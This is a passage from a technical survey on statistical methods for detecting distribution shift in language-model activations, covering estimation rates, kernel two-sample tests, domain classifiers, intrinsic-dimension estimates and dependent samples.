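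Rates also omit constants, which matters at d = 768. The ripple proof cuts the space into equal small cubes. Cutting every axis once makes 2^768 cubes, and the formula for m gives that many only when n reaches about 2^388. Taken literally, the construction proves nothing about a sample of 1,000 points in 768 dimensions. Part of it can be rescued by using densities that vary along only a few coordinates, since these also belong to the class. With two cubes per axis and constants ignored, 1,000 points are enough for ripples along about 12 coordinates, where the exponent is 0.4. The factor of 2^97 therefore describes how slowly the worst-case error falls as n becomes very large, but it isn't an estimate of how many prompts a particular team needs.

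The upper bounds on the estimators' error also contain unspecified constants that can grow quickly with the dimension, so even a rate of $n^{-1/2}$ doesn't guarantee a usable estimate from 1,000 points.

The rates would be very different if the vectors lay near a surface of low intrinsic dimension, because distances between points would depend on the surface's dimension rather than the number of coordinates in each vector. The density-based theorems wouldn't apply as they stand, because data confined to such a surface have no density in the full space. A team that only needs to detect a shift faces different, often milder limits.

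## Theory of testing: detecting a difference without measuring it

A two-sample test needs only a statistic that behaves differently when P and Q differ, so it can succeed where a divergence estimate fails, as in the earlier 4,096-dimensional example. The permutation procedure keeps the false-alarm rate at 5% in any number of dimensions, but it does not improve the test's power. Over a whole class of rough densities, the limit on detection worsens with dimension as fast as the limit on estimation.

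### False alarms in any dimension

Shuffling the labels 19 times gives 20 values of the statistic, including the one from the true labels. If P = Q and the points are independent draws, the true-label value has a 1 in 20 chance of being the largest, so a test that rejects only when it is the largest has a false-alarm rate of 5%, or slightly less if values can tie.

The argument works for any statistic, sample size and dimension, however rough the densities are. Hagrass and Sriperumbudur (2026), in *Regularization vs. Convolution in Kernel-Based Hypothesis Testing*, note that it makes the MMD test exact in finite samples. Other thresholds for MMD rely on approximating its distribution under P = Q, which has no simple closed form.

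But the guarantee covers only false alarms. If the statistic were a random number unrelated to the data, the test would still have a 5% false-alarm rate, but it would also detect a real shift only 5% of the time.

### The smallest detectable difference

The power a test can achieve depends on the class of densities and the distance between them. The minimax separation is the smallest distance at which some test detects every pair in the class with at least a given power, say 80%. At smaller distances, every test has less than that power for some pairs.

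The statistician Yuri Ingster worked this out in one dimension, for one sample and a known density. Arias-Castro, Pelletier and Saligrama (2016), in *Remember the Curse of Dimensionality*, extended his result to two samples and any dimension. For densities of smoothness s on the unit cube, with n points in each sample, the smallest detectable L2 distance (the square root of the squared L2 distance) is of order

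$$\Delta_n\asymp n^{-2s/(4s+d)} .$$

In *On the Optimality of Gaussian Kernel Based Nonparametric Tests against Smooth Alternatives*, Li and Yuan (2019) proved the same limit for densities on all of d-dimensional space, using a definition of smoothness based on Fourier transforms.

The lower bound uses the same ripples that limit estimation, here added to a uniform P to make Q. Below the limit, the false-alarm and miss probabilities of any test add up to at least one half in the worst case. This holds even if the tester knows P exactly, so a larger reference sample cannot remove the limit. When the samples differ in size, the smaller one determines the rate, as *Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features* (2024) also notes.

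A version of the chi-squared test reaches the limit. It cuts each axis into κ intervals, counts the reference points $M_k$ and deployment points $N_k$ in each of the $\kappa^d$ cells, and adds up $(M_k-N_k)^2$. When the square is expanded, each pair of points that share a cell adds to the sum if both come from the same sample and subtracts from it if they come from different samples. The sum is n² times a squared MMD estimate whose kernel equals 1 for two points in the same cell and 0 otherwise.

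The best κ is about $n^{2/(4s+d)}$, rounded down. For s = 2 and d = 768, this stays at 1 until n reaches 2^388, so the test's rate-optimality is relevant only for samples too large to collect. With 1,000 prompts in each sample, the test puts every point in one cell, and its statistic is always zero.

### Why testing has no general advantage

Squaring the smallest detectable distance puts it on the same scale as the estimation error and gives $n^{-4s/(4s+d)}$. This matches the limit that Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved for estimating a Rényi integral when s is below d/4, which for s = 2 means every dimension above eight. With s = 2 and d = 768, halving either the smallest detectable squared distance or the estimation error takes 2^97 times as much data. Halving the distance itself takes 2^194 times as much.

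The link exists because an accurate estimator of squared L2 distance always yields a test, which rejects when the estimate is clearly above zero. An estimator that beat $n^{-4s/(4s+d)}$ over the whole class would yield a test that beat the detection limit, which is impossible. For s below d/4, this argument also proves the limit that Krishnamurthy and colleagues only conjectured for squared L2 distance.

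Testing has an advantage for smoother densities. With s = 2 and d = 4, tests can detect squared distances of order $n^{-0.67}$, while estimates have errors of order $n^{-0.5}$. For 1,000 points, these are 0.01 and 0.03, ignoring constants. An estimate of squared distance is much less noisy when the true distance is near zero than when it is large, and a test requires knowing only how noisy the estimate is at zero.

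### Shifts of a fixed shape

The worst case may be far from any shift that occurs in deployment. Arias-Castro and colleagues contrast it with shifts of the form q = p + εh, where the shape h stays fixed as the sample size n grows. Several older tests can detect such a shift in any dimension once ε is large compared with $n^{-1/2}$. Arias-Castro and colleagues find this kind of guarantee hard to motivate when neither distribution is known, and argue that it hides the effect of dimension.

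Assuming a fixed shape seems reasonable for monitoring. If users start asking more medical questions, the resulting difference does not become finer as the number of logged prompts n grows, unlike the worst-case ripples. However, the constant in the $n^{-1/2}$ rate depends on h and may be enormous, and with 1,000 prompts it matters more than the rate.

Arias-Castro and colleagues also give an intuitive argument for the effect of dimension, which is weaker than it looks. The inner cube with sides from ¼ to ¾ takes up only $2^{-d}$ of the unit cube. In 20 dimensions, the chance that any of 1,000 uniform points falls there is about 0.1%, so no test can detect a difference confined to it. But if the densities are bounded by a modest constant, the inner cube also holds almost none of the probability, so the total variation distance is tiny and missing the shift would hardly matter. The ripples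 are a more serious problem because they can fill the whole cube.

Low intrinsic dimension helps more. If P and Q lie on the same surface of dimension d₀, then d₀ replaces d in the detection limit. The chi-squared test achieves this even when the surface is unknown, because empty cells add nothing to the sum. With d₀ = 10 and s = 1, halving the detectable distance takes 128 times as much data, and 1,000 points are enough for two cells per axis. The best cell size depends on s and d₀, which the team doesn't know, but trying several sizes increases the detectable distance by at most a factor of order $\sqrt{\log n}$. The result doesn't cover distributions on two different surfaces. Arias-Castro and colleagues suspect that good tests for that case would have to use the geometry of the surfaces.

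### MMD: accurate estimates, falling power

Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014) showed in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* that the MMD test can lose power as the dimension grows, even though the error of an MMD estimate falls as $n^{-1/2}$ in every dimension.

Reddi and colleagues point out that simulations can produce almost any relation between power and dimension, depending on how the shift grows with dimension. Let P be a standard normal distribution and give Q a mean of (1, 1, …, 1). The KL divergence is then d/2, so each added coordinate makes the problem easier. With a mean of (1, 0, …, 0), it stays at 0.5. Earlier papers had used both set-ups without justifying the choice, and found that power fell slowly with the first and rapidly with the second. Reddi and colleagues propose holding the KL divergence fixed to make the comparison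 fair. When they did this in simulations with normal distributions, power fell with dimension at every bandwidth they tried, whether the distributions differed in mean or in the variance of one coordinate.

Their formula for MMD helps explain this. For two normal distributions with identity covariance and means a distance ‖δ‖ apart, a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth σ gives

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=2\Big(1+\frac{2}{\sigma^2}\Big)^{-d/2}\Big(1-e^{-\|\delta\|^2/(2\sigma^2+4)}\Big).$$

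With ‖δ‖ = 1 and σ = 1, squared MMD is 0.18 in one dimension and about 10^−978 in 4,096. A common remedy is the median heuristic, which sets σ to the median distance between points, here about 91. Squared MMD is then 0.00007. In general, it shrinks roughly as 1/d under this heuristic while the KL divergence stays at 0.5. (The heuristic isn't always the best choice. For Laplace distributions with a Laplace kernel, Reddi and colleagues got more power from much larger bandwidths.)

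The dimension-free error bound is too loose to be useful for values this small. With 1,000 points in each sample, it guarantees with 95% probability that the estimate of squared MMD is within 0.59 of the true value, but 0.59 is about 8,000 times that value. The test would still almost always reject on this example, because the actual noise in the estimate has a standard deviation of only about 0.000013, and the shuffled values would have a similarly small spread.

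A small MMD is therefore not a problem in itself, since multiplying the kernel by a million would enlarge MMD without changing the test. What matters is the ratio of squared MMD to its noise. Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues (2015), in *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs*, worked this out for shifts in the mean. With identity covariance and a shift that is small compared with $\sqrt{d/n}$,

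$$\text{power}\approx\Phi\Big(-z_\alpha+\frac{n\|\delta\|^2}{\sqrt{8d}}\Big),$$

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and $z_\alpha$ is 1.645 for a 5% false-alarm rate. The fraction is the signal-to-noise ratio. For a shift of length one and 1,000 points, it is 5.5 in 4,096 dimensions, and power is nearly 100%. With ten times as many dimensions, power falls to 54%, and with a hundred times as many it falls to 14%.

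Ramdas and colleagues found that the Gaussian-kernel MMD test has the same power against a mean shift as a test designed only for mean shifts, even though it can also detect other differences. The exact bandwidth doesn't matter as long as it is well above the median heuristic's value. They couldn't prove the result at the median itself, but their experiments suggest that it holds there too. They also proved that, for normal data with identity covariance, no test has higher worst-case power across mean shifts of a given length.

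Real activations may not fit these assumptions. For a general covariance matrix Σ, the noise in the squared distance between means is proportional to the square root of the trace of Σ². For independent coordinates, this trace is the sum of the squared variances. If one of the 4,096 coordinates had variance 1,000 and the others variance 1, the noise would be about 16 times as large, and shifts in the other coordinates would be much harder to detect. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation would fix this example. Hotelling's test, the classical remedy, adjusts for the full covariance matrix, but it requires inverting an estimate of that matrix, which is impossible with only 2,000 points in 4,096 dimensions.

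### Choosing or learning the kernel

A kernel determines which differences a test is sensitive to. Hagrass and Sriperumbudur write squared MMD as a weighted sum over patterns in the data, from coarse to fine. The weights fall towards zero as the patterns get finer, so a kernel that stays fixed as the sample grows gives very little weight to fine differences and therefore does not reach the best rate.

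Li and Yuan correct this by shrinking the bandwidth of a Gaussian kernel as n grows, which achieves the optimal rate $n^{-2s/(4s+d)}$. *Minimax optimality of permutation tests* (2020) shows that the test still achieves this rate when its threshold comes from shuffling the data. Another method, spectral regularisation, keeps the patterns and evens out their weights. Hagrass and Sriperumbudur proved that both methods work by satisfying the same condition on the kernel's Fourier transform. With regularisation, kernels such as the Laplace reach the optimal rate at a fixed bandwidth if the distributions meet a further condition, which holds for distributions on a bounded region. For the Gaussian kernel, their analysis still requires the bandwidth to shrink.

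The bandwidth should shrink as $n^{-2/(4s+d)}$, which is very slow in high dimensions. With s = 2 and d = 768, it should shrink by less than 2% when the sample grows from 1,000 to a million. The theory therefore gives the team no useful guidance on which bandwidth to start with, although the choice can matter a great deal. One of Li and Yuan's simulations compared a standard normal with a version that had five narrow spikes added. With 200 points from each, power varied widely with the bandwidth.

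Aggregated tests use many bandwidths instead of choosing one. As *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023) describes it, the best-known version, MMDAgg, runs a test with each kernel in a collection and rejects if any of them does, with a stricter threshold for each test to keep the overall false-alarm rate at its target. MMDAgg comes within a factor of order log log n of the optimal rate without knowing the smoothness s. Li and Yuan's version, which takes the largest standardised MMD over a range of bandwidths, has a similar guarantee, but only when s is at least d/4, or 192 derivatives at d = 768.

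The team could learn a kernel instead of choosing a standard one. It would train a neural network on half of each sample and apply a Gaussian kernel to the network's outputs. A sensible training objective is the estimated MMD² divided by its standard deviation, since the test's power depends mainly on that ratio. The team would then run the permutation test on the other half of each sample.

The split is essential, because a kernel fitted to the test data would find differences that aren't there. In the 4,096-dimensional example with no shift at all, the two sample means are still about 2.9 apart. Measured along the line that joins them, this is 64 times the noise to expect along a direction chosen in advance. A team that picked that direction and tested it on the same points would raise a false alarm every time. (Relearning the kernel after every shuffle would also be valid, but far slower.)

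Santoro and Panaretos (2025), in *Likelihood Ratio Tests by Kernel Gaussian Embedding*, compare the covariances of the two distributions as well as their means after the kernel's feature map, treating each distribution as a Gaussian in feature space. The KL divergence between these Gaussians is infinite if P and Q differ at all, so their test uses a regularised version. They report large gains in power in simulations and on real data, particularly for weak signals in high dimensions. Such gains are possible for particular kinds of shift, but no test can do better than the minimax limit over the whole smooth class.

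### Domain classifiers

A domain classifier can detect shift by predicting which sample each point came from. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) describes a version that splits both samples in half, trains the classifier on the first halves and measures its accuracy on the second halves. If P = Q, no classifier can do better than chance on new data, so a binomial test on the number of correct predictions gives a p-value. With 500 held-out points from each sample, the test rejects at the 5% level if the classifier gets at least 527 of the 1,000 right.

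The accuracy also says something about the size of the shift. Let A be the set of inputs that the classifier labels "deployment". It is right about a reference point with probability 1 − P(A) and about a deployment point with probability Q(A). If both kinds of point are equally common, its accuracy is

$$\mathrm{acc}=\tfrac12\big(1-P(A)\big)+\tfrac12\,Q(A)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\big(Q(A)-P(A)\big).$$

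By definition, Q(A) − P(A) cannot exceed the total variation distance. Therefore

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\ \ge\ 2\,\mathrm{acc}-1 .$$

The proof assumes nothing about the densities, the dimension or the quality of the classifier. It applies to the classifier's true accuracy, which the held-out points only estimate. If the classifier gets 600 of 1,000 right, then with 95% confidence its true accuracy is at least 57.4% and the total variation distance is at least about 0.15. When the samples differ in size, accuracy must be averaged over the two classes. Otherwise, a classifier that always predicts "reference" would score 90% on data that are 90% reference.

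Unlike most tests, this one also measures something, but it gives only a lower bound on the distance. An accuracy of 50% might mean that P and Q are equal or that the classifier is poor. The bound can also be very loose in high dimensions. For the 4,096-dimensional normal distributions with means one unit apart, the total variation distance is 0.383 and the best possible classifier is right 69% of the time. Suppose the team uses 500 points from each side to train a linear classifier that assigns each point to the nearer of the two training means. The noise in the difference between those means has length about 4, while the true shift has length 1, so the learned direction is mostly noise. The accuracy is about 55%, which gives a lower bound of about 0.1 on total variation, although the test would still detect the shift about nine times in ten.

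A domain classifier can also be seen as a learned kernel. Let A be the set of inputs the classifier labels "deployment", and let f(x) be 1 if x is in A and 0 otherwise. With the kernel k(x, y) = f(x)f(y), MMD equals |Q(A) − P(A)|.

### What knowing the direction is worth

The same normal distributions show how much a test gains from prior knowledge of the shift. Both have identity covariance in 4,096 dimensions. The team has 1,000 points from each and wants to detect a shift in the mean with 80% power and a 5% false alarm rate.

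Suppose first that the team knows nothing about the direction and uses the squared distance between the sample means. A power of 80% requires the argument of Φ in the formula from Ramdas and colleagues to be 0.84. The signal-to-noise ratio must then be 1.645 + 0.84, or about 2.49, so

$$\|\delta\|^2=\frac{2.49\times\sqrt{8\times4096}}{1000}\approx0.45,\qquad \|\delta\|\approx0.67 .$$

Now suppose the team knows the direction in advance, including its sign. It projects every point onto that direction and compares two averages of 1,000 numbers. Their difference has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/1000}$, or 0.045, so the detectable shift is 2.49 × 0.045, or about 0.11. (If the team doesn't know the sign, the detectable shift is 0.125.) To detect a shift of 0.11 without knowing the direction, the team would need about 36,000 points in each sample.

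Partial knowledge gives results in between:

| What the team knows or assumes | Smallest shift detected with 80% power |
|---|---|
| The exact direction | 0.11 |
| A 32-dimensional subspace that contains the shift | about 0.22 |
| The shift is in one coordinate, but not which one | about 0.23 |
| Nothing; it tests the full mean vector | 0.67 |
| Nothing; it trains the linear domain classifier on half the data | about 0.9 |

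The third row comes from testing every coordinate separately and dividing the 5% by 4,096 (the Bonferroni correction). This works well if the whole shift is in one coordinate, but it would almost always miss a shift of 0.67 spread evenly, since each coordinate would move by only 0.01.

The detectable length for the full vector grows only as the fourth root of d, so 16 times as many dimensions double it. This is much milder than the exponential growth over the whole smooth class because the team knows the covariance and knows that both distributions are normal and can differ only in their means. A larger reference sample helps a little. With 100,000 reference points and 1,000 deployment points, the full-vector test can detect a shift of 0.48.

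The guess about direction can be rough. A test along one direction responds to the part of the shift that lies along it, so it beats the full-vector test whenever the guess is within about 80 degrees of the shift, which corresponds to a cosine above about 1/6. But a direction picked at random in 4,096 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with the shift. Even with the right sign, a test along that direction has a power of about 8% against a shift of 0.67, barely more than the false-alarm rate.

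Choosing a useful direction therefore requires information about the shift, which has to come from outside the two samples or from data set aside to learn it. For example, if the team expects more French users, it might use the average difference between English and French prompts. Reducing the vectors to a few dimensions before testing similarly assumes that the shift will appear in those dimensions. Rabanser and colleagues point out that any such reduction can hide some shifts completely, although they speculate that this rarely happens unless someone is trying to fool the detector.

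## Measurements of learned representations: do the theory's assumptions hold?

The rates in the last two sections mostly assume that P and Q have densities on the full space, that these densities are smooth and stay above a positive constant, that the two distributions overlap, and that the sample points are independent. At least the first assumption fails for learned representations. If the vectors lie near a surface with few dimensions, some methods need far less data than you would expect from the number of coordinates. However, KL divergence and total variation distance can then take their largest possible values for distributions whose samples look almost identical.

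### Vectors without a density

A language model reads tokens from a finite vocabulary, so there are only countably many possible prompts and countably many activation vectors. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, prove that the distribution of these vectors therefore has an intrinsic dimension of exactly zero at every layer. It consists of separate points with positive probability, so it has no density. (They argue that pictures are different, because one picture can change smoothly into another, and the rounding of pixel values is only a limit of the recording.)

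The proof matters little for a sample of 1,000 prompts. Long prompts rarely repeat exactly, and the gaps between the sampled vectors are far too wide to show whether the space between them is continuous. The dimension that matters for an estimator is the one at the scale of those gaps, which can be measured at least roughly.

### How nearest neighbours reveal the dimension

On a surface of dimension d₀, the number of sample points within distance r of a given point grows as $r^{d_0}$. Let $r_{i,1}$ and $r_{i,2}$ be the distances from point i to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If the density is roughly constant nearby, the ratio of the two distances exceeds ρ with probability $\rho^{-d_0}$, so its logarithm averages 1/d₀. The TwoNN estimator inverts that average:

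$$\hat d_0=\Big[\frac1n\sum_i\ln\frac{r_{i,2}}{r_{i,1}}\Big]^{-1}.$$

On a two-dimensional surface, a point's second-nearest neighbour is typically 41% further away than its nearest. In 20 dimensions the difference is 3.5%, and in 1,000 dimensions it is 0.07%. A related estimator, GRIDE, compares the distances to further neighbours, such as the 32nd and 64th, and so measures the dimension at a larger scale.

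These dimension estimates are too low when the true dimension is large, because the neighbours are too far away for the density to be constant over that distance. With 5,000 points spread uniformly over a ball in 100 dimensions, the point nearest the centre is typically about 92% of the way to the edge. Most of the points are near the edge, so a sphere around one of them that reaches its neighbours also includes empty space outside the ball. Widening the sphere adds fewer points than $r^{d_0}$ predicts, so the estimated dimension is too low.

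Schulte and Rügamer tested two estimators of intrinsic dimension, TwoNN and a maximum-likelihood version, on sets of 5,000 points drawn uniformly from balls of known dimension, with 20 datasets per dimension. Both estimators underestimated the dimension by more as it grew. Placing a 50-dimensional ball in a larger space made little difference, so the bias comes from the true dimension, not the number of coordinates.

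By a rough calculation, TwoNN would give a dimension estimate of about 400 from 10,000 points drawn from a standard normal distribution in 4,096 dimensions. That is about a tenth of the true dimension, but still far above what researchers have measured in real networks.

### Measured dimensions

In an early study, *On the Intrinsic Dimensionality of Image Representations*, Gong, Boddeti and Jain (2018) estimated the intrinsic dimension of 512-number vectors as 16 for a face-recognition network and 19 for ResNet, a general image classifier. According to *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026), Ansuini and colleagues showed in 2019 that the estimated dimension rises over the early layers of an image network and then falls towards the output. Schulte and Rügamer followed Ansuini and colleagues' procedure, using the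 TwoNN estimator on seven sets of 500 pictures. In 2023, Valeriani and colleagues reported a similar peak in the middle layers of transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

Later measurements of language models give similarly low estimates of intrinsic dimension. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports TwoNN peaks of about 19 to 22 in all six models, although their vector lengths range from 768 to 2,048. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports estimates of 5 to 38 for models with vector lengths of 768 to 4,096. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) applies TwoNN to the last-token activations of five separate sets of 10,000 Wikipedia passages. In every model, the estimate is orders of magnitude below the vector length, which is always above 3,500.

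If the coordinates varied independently and equally, the estimate would be about 400, so estimator bias alone can't explain an estimate of 20. But the estimates also depend on which texts are sampled.

Osman and colleagues demonstrated this with sets of 10,000 passages, each ending in a chosen noun. The sets ranged from one in which every passage ended in the same noun to one in which every passage ended in a different noun. They recorded Qwen3-8B's 4,096-dimensional activation at that noun. Activations for the same word cluster together, so if each word occurs more than k times, an estimator that uses k neighbours measures how one word's activation varies with context. If each word occurs at most k/2 times, GRIDE measures how the activations of different words are arranged. The switch between the two began where the theory predicted in all eight models they tested.

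The choice of words can even reverse a comparison. Nouns had a higher estimated dimension than prepositions in ordinary text, but prepositions had the higher one when Osman and colleagues used 25 words of each kind and 400 passages per word. Many chat formats end every prompt with the same marker. If the team's format does, its last-token vectors would resemble the single-noun case, so a dimension estimated on running text may not apply to them.

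Schulte and Rügamer raise the more basic objection that estimates of intrinsic dimension don't track the true dimension, even in relative terms. A layer that stretches distances by at most a constant factor cannot increase the true dimension, and nearly all common layers meet this condition (standard self-attention does so only for bounded inputs). Yet the estimates rose in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, each measured on 10,000 prompts. They found that the estimates follow a pattern much like that of an entropy measure of how evenly variance is spread across directions.

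This is a strong objection to reading the estimates as the dimension of a surface inside the network, but a weaker one to using them to judge sample sizes. The true dimension of a language model's representations is zero, so a rate based on it would only describe samples too large to collect. The estimates do reflect the distances in samples of realistic size, although the difference between 15 and 25 deserves little weight.

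### Methods that benefit from a low dimension

Weed and Bach (2017), in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, proved that the Wasserstein distance between a sample of size $n$ and its distribution shrinks at about $n^{-1/d_0}$ if the distribution lies on a well-behaved set of dimension $d_0$. The rate doesn't depend on the number of coordinates in the vectors, and the method can be used without knowing $d_0$ or the shape of the set.

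The data need not lie exactly on the set. Weed and Bach showed that if every point is within ε of it, and distances are scaled so that the data have diameter at most 1, the faster rate holds until n reaches about $(3\varepsilon)^{-d_0}$. For d₀ = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is about 170,000 points. A similar result for data in m tight clusters, which seems relevant to activations that cluster by word, gives the even faster rate $n^{-1/2}$ up to some sample size. However, the bound is $12\sqrt{m/n}$, so with 25 clusters it exceeds the diameter of the data until n reaches 3,600, and it guarantees nothing for the team's 1,000 prompts.

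For kernel tests, Cheng and Xie (2021), in *Kernel Two-Sample Tests for Manifold Data*, proved that a test with a suitable bandwidth detects a squared L2 distance of order

$$n^{-2s/(d_0+4s)}$$

between densities on a smooth surface, for smoothness s up to 2. The exponent is half of the one that the chi-squared test achieves on such a surface. Cheng and Xie suspect that their proof is loose and that the kernel test can match the better rate. Their result also covers normal noise around the surface, if the noise in each coordinate is at most of the order of the bandwidth divided by the square root of the vector length. For 4,096 coordinates, this is about 1/64 of the bandwidth.

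One experiment checked the theory on images of a handwritten 8, rotated by random angles. The two samples differed only in the distribution of the angle, so the data had one intrinsic dimension at any resolution. The test's power did not fall as the images grew from 100 to 1,600 pixels. The best bandwidth was well below the median distance between points, as the theory suggests for low-dimensional data and large samples. Another experiment compared about 6,000 handwritten digits with a second set of the same size, in which 2.5% of the images came from one narrow group of 1s. A bandwidth about a quarter of the median heuristic's value rejected the hypothesis of equal distributions more clearly than the heuristic's value did, but this comparison was run only once.

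The nearest-neighbour estimator of KL divergence does not adapt in the same way, because its formula multiplies the log distance ratios by the number of coordinates d. When the data lie on a surface, the correct factor is the surface's intrinsic dimension d₀. With d = 4,096, d₀ = 20 and samples of equal size, the estimate is about 205 times too large, so a true divergence of 0.5 nats appears as about 100 nats. One could use d₀ instead, but a 25% error in d₀ would then cause a 25% error in the divergence.

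### The rates again, with 10 and 30 dimensions

For a smoothness of 2, the table shows how many times more data it takes to halve the error or, for the kernel test, the smallest detectable squared L2 distance.

| Task | 10 dimensions | 30 dimensions | 4,096 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rényi integral, limit for any estimator | 5 | 27 | 2^513 |
| KL, first-order estimator | 11 | 360 | 2^1025 |
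| KL, nearest neighbours, light tails | 64 | 66,000 | 2^2049 |
| Wasserstein, from sample to distribution | 1,024 | 1.1 billion | 2^4096 |
| Kernel test, proved rate | 23 | 720 | 2^1026 |

The improvement is large, but several of these tasks remain impractical at 30 dimensions. For Wasserstein distance, $n^{-1/d_0}$ at n = 1,000 is 0.50 in 10 dimensions and 0.79 in 30. Ignoring constants, the first thousand points reduce the error by only about a fifth in 30 dimensions. Measured dimensions between 5 and 38 therefore include cases where estimation is feasible and cases where it isn't.

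The figures for 10 and 30 dimensions also assume that both distributions lie on the same surface and have smooth densities there. The Rényi and KL rows go beyond what is proved by the theorems, which cover densities on the full space. Using the same estimators on a surface would require knowing its shape, or at least its dimension.

### Bounded and smooth densities

In their bounded setting, Zhao and Lai assume that at least a fixed fraction of every small ball around a data point lies inside the region where the density is positive. If the data lie on a lower-dimensional surface, this fraction is zero because the surface has no volume in the full space. A solid $d$-dimensional cube satisfies the condition, but the fraction at a corner is $2^{-d}$, which is tiny when $d$ is large.

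Bounds on the density are similarly unhelpful in high dimensions. For a standard normal distribution, the log density at a randomly drawn point has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{d/2}$. In 4,096 dimensions this is 45, so the densities at two ordinary sample points can easily differ by a factor of 10^19. In 20 dimensions, the corresponding factor is about 24. Low intrinsic dimension therefore makes it much more reasonable to assume bounded densities, as long as these are densities on the surface.

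Smoothness is harder to check, since any finite sample is consistent with both a smooth density and a very jagged one. The clusters that Osman and colleagues found are indirect evidence that the density is not very smooth. In the early and middle layers, nearly all of a vector's closest neighbours came from passages that ended in the same word. In the last layers, the share fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 for the most varied sets, still far above chance. A density with a separate peak for each word would have large derivatives, which would make the constants in the error bounds large. As explained earlier, the ratio of two such densities may still be smooth if deployment only changes how common each word is.

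### When the two samples lie on different surfaces

Suppose the team's system prompt includes the current date, so every reference prompt contains a date in May and every deployment prompt contains a date in June. No prompt can occur in both periods, so the total variation distance between the two prompt distributions is 1 and the KL divergence is infinite, even if users ask the same questions. The same holds for the activation vectors, unless the network maps prompts with different dates to exactly the same vector. It holds even if the vectors moved by a tiny amount that has no effect on the answers.

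As with the parallel line segments described earlier, the Wasserstein distance reflects how little the vectors have moved. MMD with a smooth kernel also stays small if the movement is small compared with the bandwidth. But a domain classifier could reach nearly 100% accuracy by learning to recognise the date.

A common remedy is to add random noise to every vector so that the two distributions overlap. *Implicit Hypothesis Testing and Divergence Preservation in Neural Network Representations* (Aksoy, Bhattacharjee and Jung, 2026) does this to estimate KL divergence between the classes that a small network separates. The noise makes the divergence finite, but the amount of noise then determines the divergence's value. If two otherwise identical distributions on parallel surfaces lie a distance θ apart and the noise has standard deviation σ, the KL divergence is θ²/2σ². Setting σ to θ/10 gives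 50 nats, and setting it to θ/100 gives 5,000.

Aksoy and colleagues tried a range of noise levels, found that the estimates barely changed below 0.001, and used 0.000001 in their experiments. The stability of these estimates does not show that the true divergence is finite. If it is infinite, the divergence after adding noise must grow without limit as the noise shrinks. A nearest-neighbour estimate cannot capture that growth once the noise is much smaller than the gaps between sample points, because reducing the noise further hardly changes the distances.

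### Scale and dominant coordinates

The dependence of Wasserstein distance on scale, noted earlier, also matters within a single representation if a few coordinates dominate. Suppose one coordinate has a standard deviation of 100 and the others have a standard deviation of 1. Shifting any one coordinate by 1 gives a Wasserstein distance of 1. But if the coordinates are independent and normal, the KL divergence is 0.00005 when the large coordinate shifts and 0.5 when a small one does, so the shift in the large coordinate is much harder to detect.

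Scale also differs between layers. Schulte and Rügamer found that the average length of activation vectors grew across the hidden layers of all three language models, excluding the final layer, where a normalisation step changes the lengths abruptly. This growth alone can raise the Wasserstein distance from one layer to the next.

Estimates of intrinsic dimension also depend on scale. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) points out that if one coordinate of a surface is multiplied by a large enough factor, the measured dimension becomes one, because the gaps between points along that coordinate exceed the spread in all the others. This extreme case is unlikely, since with 10,000 points the factor would have to be in the tens of thousands. But several moderately dominant coordinates could still make an estimate low while a real shift occurs in coordinates with a smaller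 scale.

Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation in the reference sample removes differences in units, but it gives coordinates that contain only noise the same weight as the rest. It also doesn't help if the dominant direction is a combination of many coordinates.

### Reducing the dimension first

Reducing the vectors to 20 or 30 numbers before computing a divergence may lower the KL divergence and total variation distance almost to zero, even if the vectors have only about 20 intrinsic dimensions. By the data-processing inequality, the reduction cannot increase either quantity.

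The earlier example had 4,096 independent normal coordinates with variance 1 and 1,000 points in each sample. A mean shift of length 0.67, spread evenly over all coordinates, gives the full-vector test 80% power. If the team keeps only 32 coordinates, they contain 1/128 of the squared shift, so the remaining length is about 0.06. Power drops to 8%, and the true KL divergence drops from 0.22 to 0.002. Keeping the 32 directions with the most variance in the reference data, as principal component analysis does, helps only if the shift lies in those directions.

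Reducing representations to their measured intrinsic dimension can also lose information the network uses. Gong and colleagues trained a second network to compress the 512-number image vectors to 19 numbers, and classification accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes fell from 83.4% to 77.0%. Either the true dimension was higher than 19 or the compression was imperfect, but in both cases the compressed vectors lost some differences between images that mattered for classification.

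### Dependent samples

Logged prompts are rarely independent, since people rephrase failed questions and return with similar ones. *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure* (2013) extends Wasserstein error bounds to Markov chains and to sequences in which the dependence between points fades with time. These assumptions may fit successive turns of a conversation, but not a user who sends the same kind of request every day.

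In high dimensions, even weak dependence between prompts can cause frequent false alarms. Suppose the 1,000 reference prompts come from 1,000 users, while the 1,000 deployment prompts come from 100 users who wrote ten each. All users come from the same population, so there is no shift. If any two prompts by the same user have a correlation of 0.3 in every coordinate, the variance of the deployment mean is 3.7 times what it would be with independent prompts. Across 4,096 coordinates, this raises the expected squared distance between the sample means from 8.2 to about 19. A permutation test that shuffles individual prompts breaks up each user's prompts, so the shuffled distances still cluster around 8.2 and the test raises a false alarm almost every time. Even a correlation of 0.01 would cause a false alarm about 65% of the time.

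Keeping one prompt per user would restore the 5% rate, but it would leave only 100 deployment points. The team could instead keep each user's prompts together and shuffle whole users between the samples. This is valid if the users in both samples write similar numbers of prompts, so the team would also have to collect its reference data in groups of prompts from the same user.

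## Simulations with a known divergence: how the estimators err

We don't know the true divergence between two sets of real prompts, so we can't check an estimate against it. In a simulation, the researcher chooses both distributions and can calculate the divergence exactly. Most simulations use normal distributions, which are far simpler than activations. An estimator that fails on them is therefore unlikely to work on activations, and even one that succeeds may not.

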